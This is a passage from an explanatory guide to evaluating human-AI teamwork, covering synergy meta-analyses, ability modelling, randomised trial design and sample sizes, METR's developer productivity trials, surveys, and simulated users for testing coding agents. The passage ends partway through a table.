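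The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages describe earlier systems. Today's systems are much stronger, which would move more tasks into the group where synergy was negative. People also use them for far more open-ended work, which would have the opposite effect. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages would be a poor guide to any single task even if the systems hadn't changed. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided subtasks between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to settle whether that works better.

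Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) later re-analysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, and attributed part of the poor result to how researchers ran the experiments. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants can hardly work out when the AI is reliable.

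Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Everyday work also doesn't always provide feedback, so if the analyst includes a wrong refund, she may never hear about it.

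Newer results still depend on the baseline. The AI-assisted teams in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research* (Brodeur, 2026) outperformed one baseline but did not outperform the other. For creative work, comparing individual person-AI pairs can also miss an effect that appears only across many pairs. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small loss of diversity when people created things with AI. A researcher could find positive uplift for every writer in a group while their stories grew more alike.

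### Separating skill at the task from skill with the AI

An uplift of six points is partly a fact about the analyst's skill at the task, partly about her skill in using the agent, and partly about how hard the records were. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate these with item response theory, a family of statistical models best known from exam scoring. In its simplest form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

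P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. Riedl and Weidmann add a second ability, κ, for working with an AI. In simplified form, the method goes like this:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each question from the answers people gave to it.
2. Estimate each person's θ from the questions they answered alone.
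3. Estimate each person's κ from the questions they answered with an AI, allowing for difficulty and for which AI they used.
4. Check whether two abilities per person predict the answers better than one. If they don't, κ is only θ under another name.

The model estimates all of these together. To see what it adds, take a question of difficulty 1 and two people who both have a κ of 1.5. If κ takes the place of θ in the formula, each has a 62% chance of answering correctly with the AI. Working alone, the first person, with a θ of 0, would succeed 27% of the time, and the second, with a θ of 1, would succeed 50% of the time. Their uplifts are therefore 35 and 12 points. Ranking them by uplift would make the weaker solver look like the better collaborator, although they are equally good at working with the AI.

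Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Chang and colleagues used the same two AI models, and the subjects overlap, so this evidence may not be independent of *ChatBench*. Performance rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with the much weaker Llama. People with low solo ability gained the most, but those with high solo ability still got the best results overall. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are uplift in the terms used here because the comparison is with the person alone.

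The two abilities turned out to be distinct. In a later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) report that treating them as separate improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about five times its standard error. They also argue that people's gains came from more than copying the AI's answers. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, and those who improved most on these also tended to improve most on the questions it could solve.

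That is good evidence that people contributed something, but it doesn't show that the pairs outscored the AI. A pair can gain on the questions the AI fails and lose more on the ones it would have got right. The evidence also depends on how the researchers decided that the AI couldn't solve a question. Chang and colleagues found that model scores changed a good deal between single-letter and free-text answers, so the AI might be able to solve some of the "unsolvable" questions in another format.

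Riedl and Weidmann also looked at perspective-taking, or theory of mind, which here means working out what information the AI has and lacks, and adapting to it. For example, the analyst might realise that the agent has no information about the finance department's rule, and explain it. People who were better at this performed better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's replies also varied as the same person got better or worse at this from moment to moment.

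These are correlations, so they don't show that training people in perspective-taking would help. Riedl and Rosas also write that AI gives no benefit to people whose theory of mind is zero. They estimate that benefit at −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. Both ends of the interval are close in size to the 0.80 improvement they report on questions the AI couldn't solve, so the estimate is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial loss.

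### Why the most accurate system may not be the best teammate

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) showed that, of two AI systems, the one with the higher solo score can be the wrong choice to work with a person, even if that person behaves perfectly rationally.

In their model, the AI recommends an answer and states its confidence. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving a case costs λ points of effort. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, accepting pays off when the AI's confidence is at least

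c = a − λ / (1 + β)

Take a person who is always right (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. The threshold is then 0.75. She accepts anything the AI is at least 75% sure of and solves the rest. Now give her 100 cases and a choice of two systems whose stated confidence is accurate:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining cases | 60, at 70% confidence | 40, at 50% confidence |
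| Accuracy alone | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the person has to solve | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions together | 98 | 97 |
| Total points | 66 | 74 |

With P, she accepts 40 answers, of which 38 are right and 2 wrong, for 36 points. She solves the other 60 cases herself at half a point each, which brings her total to 66. With Q, she earns 54 points from the answers she accepts and 20 from the cases she solves, for a total of 74. P is more accurate than Q on the uncertain cases, but she solves those herself, so the extra accuracy doesn't raise her score.

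Q scores higher because it saves the person effort. The team makes one more error with Q, which loses 2 points, but she solves 20 fewer cases, which avoids a 10-point deduction. If the researcher counted only correct decisions, P would score higher, by 98 to 97. Which one is the better teammate therefore depends on whether the study counts the person's time.

Bansal and colleagues also trained systems to maximise the team's points directly, but these results were less convincing. On an artificial data set built to illustrate the argument, a simple classifier became much less accurate while the team's points rose. On all four real data sets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the points the team would actually have earned fell. With the simple classifier, they fell from 0.80 to 0.765 per case on the hospital data. No people took part, since a formula stood in for the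 rational person. The paper proves that the most accurate system *can* be the wrong choice, but it does not show that this happens often.

### Giving an agent feedback

Researchers can also start with the AI agent alone and ask what a person adds. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job. A job counted as complete only if the agent's work met every criterion the experts had marked as critical or important.

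The agent first worked alone. When it failed, an expert could explain which criteria it had missed, and the agent tried again.

| Model behind the agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

With feedback, agents completed between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs they tried again. The agents were 2025 models, and current models would probably complete more jobs alone.

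The comparison lacks a third condition, in which the agent tries again without feedback, to show how much of the improvement comes from the expert. Agents don't produce the same work every time, so some failed jobs might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Jobs that passed the first time also kept their pass, so the completion rate after feedback could never be lower than the rate before it. If retrying without feedback fixed 10% of GPT-5's failures, its completion rate would rise by about 8 points, more than half of the 14-point gain. Upwork also has an interest in the answer, because its business is hiring out people.

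Yi and colleagues offer a useful formula for deciding when feedback is worth its price. If a method with success rate s₂ and cost c₂ replaces one with success rate s₁ and cost c₁, it pays for itself when a completed job is worth more than

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

Suppose expert feedback adds $20 to the average cost of a job. For Claude Sonnet 4, the break-even value is 20 / (0.512 − 0.398), or about $175. The $20 must cover checking every job, because someone has to find out which ones failed. If a plain retry would have achieved part of the gain, the true break-even value is higher.

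### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Comparison to make |
|---|---|
| Do people do this work better with the system? | Similar people without it, in the same time |
| Does a person improve on what the system does alone? | The system alone, with the same computing budget |
| Is the pair better than either alternative? | The better of the person alone and the system alone |
| Which of two systems should a team use? | Similar people working with each system |
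| Is more checking time worth paying for? | The same pair with fewer minutes |
| Does feedback help an agent more than a retry would? | The agent trying again without feedback |

The person-alone comparison usually costs the most, and randomised trials are the strongest way to make it. Running the system alone costs much less, so a study that already has participants should nearly always include that condition. With both comparisons for the refund report, the chain would know that the agent helps the analyst and that her corrections currently do more harm than good. It could respond by training her, giving her more time, or limiting her checks to records the agent is unsure about.

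Some tasks have no solo baseline because neither a person nor an AI system can attempt them alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave such tasks out of their analysis. Riedl and Rosas suggest randomly pairing people with systems and measuring each partner's skill on other tasks to estimate what the combination adds.

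## Running studies with real participants

If the retail chain compared analysts who already use the agent with those who don't, it couldn't be sure that the agent explained any difference, because the early users may have been better analysts to begin with. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance and tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

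Medicine has detailed rules for randomized controlled trials, while AI research has few. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, adapts rules from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines. The authors used a language model to suggest candidate guidelines, then selected and revised them. The guidelines are a helpful checklist, but the authors write that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

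### Choosing people and tasks

A trial's result applies most directly to people like its participants, doing similar work. Chang and colleagues accepted almost anyone in the United States who was fluent in English and registered with Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Becker, Rush and colleagues wanted experts for METR's first trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

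*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring all participants' expertise and their experience with AI before assigning anyone to a group. Without these measurements, the retail chain would struggle to tell whether the agent helps newcomers more than experienced staff.

The researcher can assign tasks or let participants bring their own. Assigned tasks have known answers and are the same for everyone. Participants' own tasks are more realistic, but they differ in difficulty and may have no answer key. In METR's study, developers listed real bugs and feature requests from their projects and split anything large into pieces of two hours or less.

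METR defined these tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI. Some earlier field studies instead counted lines of code or code changes. Both counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code or a developer may divide the same work into smaller changes.

### Assigning access to AI

A researcher can randomise people or tasks. If she randomises people, each participant works either with the AI agent or without it throughout the study. If she randomises tasks, as METR did, each participant does some tasks with the agent and others without it, so she can compare the same person's work under both conditions.

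Randomising which tasks each analyst does with the agent requires fewer participants than randomising which analysts get the agent, but what an analyst learns from it on one task may help her on a later task without it. Randomising analysts avoids this problem, though colleagues can still pass on tips or share an account. If that seems likely, researchers should randomise whole teams.

In a small study, random assignment can easily put most of the experts in one group. For studies with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend first sorting participants by expertise and AI experience, then randomising within each category in small balanced batches.

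### How many people to recruit

Suppose analysts classify 60% of difficult refund records correctly without the agent, and the chain wants to be able to detect an improvement to 70%. The standard formula for the number of independent answers in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So

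n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The chain therefore needs about 353 independent answers per group. It would be cheaper to ask each analyst about ten records, but ten answers from one person aren't independent, because a good analyst tends to get most of them right. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. With m answers per person, the researcher multiplies the sample by

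1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten records and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The chain needs about 671 answers per group, or 68 people. More records per person help less and less:

| Records per person | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 40 | 1,730 | 44 |

The chain will need at least 36 people per group, however many records each person classifies. It can recruit fewer people by having every analyst work both with and without the agent. If each analyst classifies five records each way, and the agent helps everyone equally, the chain needs about 64 people in total instead of 136. It would need more if some analysts benefit much more than others.

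*Principles and Guidelines* proposes a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, because early studies in a new field set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. This raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of people needed per group from 68 to 114. But the extra participants would make many studies of experts too expensive, and METR's first trial would not have met the threshold. A small team may spend its money better by publishing its analysis plan in advance and honestly reporting a wide interval.

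The paper also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. The improvement from 60% to 70% is only about 0.2 standard deviations, so a researcher who planned for 0.3 would recruit roughly half the people needed to detect it. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

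### The interface, the training and the records

If the group with the agent also gets a faster search box, the trial can't separate the agent's effect from the search box's. The guidelines therefore recommend giving the other group the same interface with the AI features switched off. METR didn't require this, and some of its developers used Cursor's code editor when AI was allowed and their favourite editor when it wasn't. When Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who used similar editors with and without AI, the result was much the same.

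Small choices in the interface also affect how people use the model. Chang and colleagues turned off copying of the question text to imitate someone who has a question in mind and nothing to paste. They also required participants to send the model at least one message per question. They gave no advice on how to write it, while METR trained its developers to prompt Cursor, accept its changes and undo them. Both approaches are reasonable, but a trial that includes training measures what people can do after it.

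The researcher should also use the same model version throughout the study. If the supplier replaces the model in the second week, the analysts will have used two different systems under one name.

Working time is hard to record accurately. The developers in METR's study reported their own working time, and Becker and colleagues checked the reports against screen recordings. Both methods gave almost the same estimate of the effect. For outcomes that need judgement, such as the quality of a report, graders shouldn't know which reports involved AI, and at least two should grade some of the same work so that researchers can check whether they agree.

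People don't always do what the trial assigns. In the recordings that METR's team labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of 54 tasks where it wasn't. The main analysis should still keep each task in its assigned group, because people who ignore their assignment may differ from the rest. This *intention-to-treat* analysis measures the effect of having access to AI.

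The researcher can then estimate the effect of actually using AI. Suppose access to the agent raises accuracy by 6 points, and analysts use it on 84% of records where they may and 6% where they may not, roughly METR's rates. If access matters only through use, the effect of using it is

6 / (0.84 − 0.06) ≈ 7.7 points

### Analysing by person and by task

A simple comparison of averages can mislead when tasks vary in difficulty. In METR's trial, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they had also turned out slightly harder by chance. Before each assignment, the developers had forecast how long the task would take without AI, so Becker and colleagues could use the forecast to adjust for difficulty:

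log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, F is the forecast, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The analysis estimates the constants α and δ, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives 19%, the trial's main result. AI couldn't have directly influenced the forecasts, because the developers made them before they knew whether they could use it.

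The analysis also has to account for the number of people. METR had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, so one unusual developer could affect many of the tasks. Becker and colleagues got similar margins of error when they grouped each developer's tasks together, but the interval became somewhat wider when they repeatedly resampled both the developers and their tasks. The number of different tasks matters too. If every analyst classifies the same ten refunds, the trial may show only that the agent is good at those ten.

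### What ChatBench found in each subject

Each participant in *ChatBench* answered three benchmark questions alone and then nine with a model. Chang and colleagues assigned the subject, the questions and the model at random. They also randomised whether people tried each of the nine questions themselves before they could use the model.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b both date from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered in free text and when people could use them immediately.

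| Subject | Model | People alone | Model alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 |
| | Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 |
| | Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| | Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 |
| | Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 |
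| | Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone in those subjects. On moral scenarios, people with Llama did far better than Llama alone but no better than they had done without it.

The table also shows how noisy such results are. On college maths questions answered without a model, people in the GPT-4o group got 28% right and people in the Llama group got 40%. Chance probably explains most of that 12-point gap. The smaller differences in the table, such as Llama's 62% against 67% in physics, could easily be due to chance too.

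The conversations help explain why people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of them. In another 43% it gave no clear answer, and in the rest it gave a wrong one. Most of these people hadn't passed on the full question, and often asked something related that left out information the model needed. So most of these errors began with what the person told the model, and relatively few people rejected a correct answer. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages may contain some errors.

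Some participants tried each question on their own before answering it with a model. Their results measure uplift more directly, because the same person answered the same question twice. With the model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Paying people for correct answers might have tempted them to look answers up elsewhere. In a pilot, payment raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Pilot participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of those new answers matched the model's, which suggests that few people cheated.

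Bean and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in medicine, between how accurate models were on their own and how accurate members of the public were when using them. Patients have to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning, which makes their job harder than that of the people in *ChatBench*, who had the whole question on the screen.

### METR's first trial with developers

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had predicted larger savings than the developers did, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

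The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they wrongly thought AI made them faster, which may be why they kept using it when they were free to stop. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers went on using Cursor after the trial. A developer can sensibly accept a slower tool that is less tiring, but most of them weren't knowingly making that trade because they didn't realize the tool was slower.

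In the recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They also spent slightly more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown seemed larger on familiar work. One maintainer of a specialised part of a project saw no way the agent could do better than him.

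Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them, including the developers' optimism about AI, their knowledge of the code, and the size of the projects. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly. They also say AI may speed up work on new or unfamiliar software. The trial is good evidence about expert developers using early-2025 tools, but it tells us little about anyone else.

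If people get better with a tool during a trial, an average over the whole trial understates what they can do by the end. Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks, and the slowdown stayed about the same. Developers seemed to gain only after 50 hours with Cursor, but that finding rested on one person. A second developer later said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding his tasks reduced the apparent gain from about 25% to roughly zero.

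### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

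If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will underestimate the average time saved. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30, and all 100 would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 22%, but if developers withhold those 30 tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully it randomises the rest.

The first trial probably also had some of this bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a LessWrong forum post, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended jobs also stayed out because they were harder to describe for the study. The true slowdown may therefore have been smaller than 19%, though one participant's account can't show by how much.

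*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to estimate the bias in the second trial. Allowing for missing tasks and developers raised the estimated overall speedup from 6% to 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, so the 20% figure shows how much selection might matter and isn't a best guess.

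The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others started an agent and did something else while it worked, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR listed several changes it could make:

- *Shorter, more intensive sessions*, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the conditions.
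- *Fixed tasks*, which participants can't withhold. These would lose the realism of the original design.
- *Randomising people instead of tasks*. Nobody would hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need a larger sample.
- *Other evidence*, such as logs of everyday use, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

For the retail chain, a short session with fixed records looks like the best choice. An analyst who wouldn't give up the agent for a month might well give it up for an afternoon. A short session can't show how her skills change over a year, but the results would cover most of the chain's analysts.

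### Asking people how much AI helps them

A questionnaire avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI, because nobody has to stop using it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answer for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as valuable with AI, depending on the question's wording.

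The time AI saves on a task can overstate its value because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a day without it. She has saved that time only if she would have built the dashboard anyway, and it may not matter much to her project.

There are several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

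Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial did many of their tasks around then, and AI slowed them down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimates might still be right. But the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points immediately after doing the work, and an estimate from memory a year later is unlikely to be more accurate.

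Self-reports are still useful alongside measured results. A researcher running a trial should ask participants to estimate AI's effect before and after, as METR did. This takes a few minutes, and comparing the estimates with the measured effect shows whether people can tell when AI is helping them.

### Reporting a result before it goes out of date

Developers did most of the tasks in METR's first trial in February and March 2025. By the time the results appeared in July, stronger models such as Claude Opus 4 were available. The participant who wrote on LessWrong thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later. That is fair if the result is cited as a measure of current tools, but the finding that people misjudged their own speed may hold for longer.

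Researchers can prepare for this by keeping the tasks, scoring rules and software so that a trial is easy to repeat. They can then test a new model without participants within days, and recruit people again only if the change looks large. They shouldn't simply reuse the old scores of people working without AI, because new participants may differ from the earlier ones.

*Principles and Guidelines* includes a template for stating a result, with places for the population and task, the kind of access, the comparison, the period, and the effect with its interval. The result of METR's first trial would read something like this: between February and June 2025, among 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, permission to use AI (mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) increased the time per task by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) compared with working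 without generative AI. This is much longer than "AI slows developers down", but it lets a reader in 2026 see how narrow the result is.

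## Using simulated users in place of people

A user simulator lets a researcher test a system's side of a conversation without recruiting anyone. Cost is the main reason to use one. The benchmark SWE-Together compared seven coding models by running each twice on 109 tasks. This took 1,526 sessions, which averaged between 11 and 39 minutes depending on the model. Few researchers could afford to pay people to sit through all of them, and each additional model would add 218 more.

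Simulators also make tests easier to repeat. If the analyst tries two agents on the same refund report, she already knows the finance department's rule the second time and will probably mention it at once. A simulator can start each test with no memory of the previous one.

The simplest way to simulate a user is to give a language model a goal and tell it to play the user. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, does this to simulate shoppers and airline passengers. This gives the researcher little control over what the simulated customer says or when. The four designs below give more control, each in a different way.

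### A script with fixed triggers

In a script, the researcher writes every message in advance and decides what event will trigger it. A script for the refund report might go like this:

1. At the start, ask for a report that dates each refund by when the money was returned.
2. After the agent's first query to the refunds table, tell it to switch to purchase dates.
3. When the agent delivers the charts, end the session.

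RealCLI, which tests whether agents accept corrections while they work, uses a scripted user, so every agent gets the same words at the same point. But a scripted user can't answer a question the script's writer didn't expect, such as which stores to include. And if the agent finds the finance rule by itself and uses purchase dates from the start, it still gets the second message, which is an instruction to do what it has already done.

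### Replaying a recorded user

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, started from recordings of developers working with coding agents. They kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, choosing ones where they could restore the original code, tell what the user wanted, and check the result. A new agent gets the same code and the same first request. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator works as follows:

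1. The software summarises what the agent did, said and changed.
2. A language model compares this summary with notes on the recording, which list what the original user wanted and what prompted each follow-up message.
3. The model chooses one of five actions: stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to check something external. Silence is the default.
4. If the model chose to speak, the agent receives the message and starts its next turn.

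The model can reword the original messages but should keep their aims and order. It can't interrupt a turn, so it could play the analyst who hears about the finance rule ten minutes into the job only if the agent happened to stop around then.

To check the simulator, Wu and colleagues split each recorded session into separate requests. *Recall* measures how completely the simulator conveyed them, and *precision* measures how well its messages stayed within what the original user wanted. Their combined score is

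Intent Coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

If the simulator conveys four of five requests and half of its messages stay in scope, the score is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. In the experiment, the score was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven models and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. The narrow range suggests that every model had a similar task. That task differed somewhat from the original user's, because the simulator left out more than a quarter of the original requests (recall was 0.71 to 0.74).

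A second score, User Correction, measures how much the simulated user had to put the agent right:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while in a nudge the user only hints at doubt. Two corrections and three nudges give a User Correction score of 2.6. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with a score of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with a score of 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between the score and the share of tasks solved was −0.92.

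Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less steering. Some of that relationship follows from how steering is measured, since an agent that does the job properly leaves the user little to correct. The steering score would be more informative if it differed between models that solve the same share of tasks, but the only such pair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both solved 58% and both scored 1.59.

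Four people also looked at pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and guessed which was real. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This is encouraging, but a simulated user who seems real may still ask for things the real user would not.

### Generating new replies from a recorded user's intents

When a new agent does something the recorded agent never did, none of the recorded messages may fit. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, therefore built a simulator that writes new replies. Language models first turn the recording into an *intent model* with three parts:

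- *Intents* are what the user wanted, such as a fixed bug or an explanation.
- *Criteria* define what the agent must do to satisfy each intent.
- *Conditions* record what led the user to raise an intent or drop it.

In one recording, a developer asked for a command-line tool to print its help text when a required option was missing. A review of the change suggested adding a hint explaining why the help text appears, and the developer asked for the hint if it was small. The intent model stores the hint as an intent, with the condition that a review suggests it.

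After each agent turn, the simulator takes three steps:

1. *Assess.* A language model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions now hold.
2. *Update.* Ordinary code changes the state of each intent. An intent is blocked until its conditions hold, then open, then raised once the simulated user has mentioned it. It can also be dropped, or abandoned if the agent makes no progress.
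3. *Respond.* A language model chooses what to say about the open and unfinished intents, and writes it in the recorded user's style, down to the punctuation and whether they say "please".

In one replay, the new agent approved the change in its review without suggesting a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another, the agent suggested a hint and the simulated user asked for it. A script that requested a hint after every review would have done so in both replays.

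Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They compared it with SWE-Together's simulator and two others that received the same intents and criteria. One was only told to play the user. The other, SWE-Interact, plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. The first two tests measured how closely each simulator's replies matched the real user's, first on the original recordings and then on paraphrased versions.

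The third test dealt with new behaviour by the agent, for which no real reply exists. The researchers found actions that the real user had objected to, then told one agent to repeat them and another to avoid them. A faithful simulator should give the second agent an easier time. To measure this, they multiplied the percentage of goals the agent met, s, by a factor for how much the user had to say:

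adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 60% of the goals and the real user sent five messages, the adjusted score is 90 when the simulated user sends three and 40 when it sends eight.

| Simulator | Similarity to real replies (0–100) | Similarity on paraphrased sessions (0–100) | How often the agent that avoided mistakes won (%) |
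|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6 |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3 |

Of the four, only SWE-WhatIf told the two agents apart clearly better than chance (50%). Its similarity score of 49.1 is less impressive, because it corresponds to about 3 on the judge's five-point scale. Language models did the judging in all three tests.

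The simulators also made different mistakes. In 96% of the replays with SWE-Together's simulator, the simulated user at some point let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. If that also happens in SWE-Together's own experiments, a low User Correction score may partly reflect the simulated user's failure to object. SWE-WhatIf's simulated users asked for work the real user never wanted, such as running the checks again, in 52% of replays. A language model labelled these errors, and its labels agreed substantially with a researcher's hand labels on a sample (a Cohen's κ of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

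Kim and colleagues then ranked five models and compared the result with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, SWE-WhatIf ranked one differently from Agent Arena (τ = 0.8) and SWE-Together ranked two differently (τ = 0.6), so SWE-WhatIf agreed more closely with Agent Arena by only one pair. SWE-WhatIf's ranking also depended on the kind of user. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where none of the user's later requests depended on what happened during the work, but fourth on tasks where some did.

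Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Fourteen of them changed how they ranked the agents after reading the replays, but each replay lasted at most three turns, and nobody checked whether the new rankings suited their later work.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

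A researcher can build a simulated user by training a model on messages people actually typed, instead of giving the model a description of a user. Chang and colleagues did this with their *ChatBench* conversations, in which people used a model to answer exam questions. Their simulator writes a first message based on the question, and after each reply it either writes another message or chooses an answer.

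A conversation with k messages from the person gives k + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer. Someone who sent three messages and then chose B therefore provides four examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. They then checked how well the simulated users' accuracy on each question predicted that of real users:

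| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o answering | Correlation, Llama answering |
|---|---|---|
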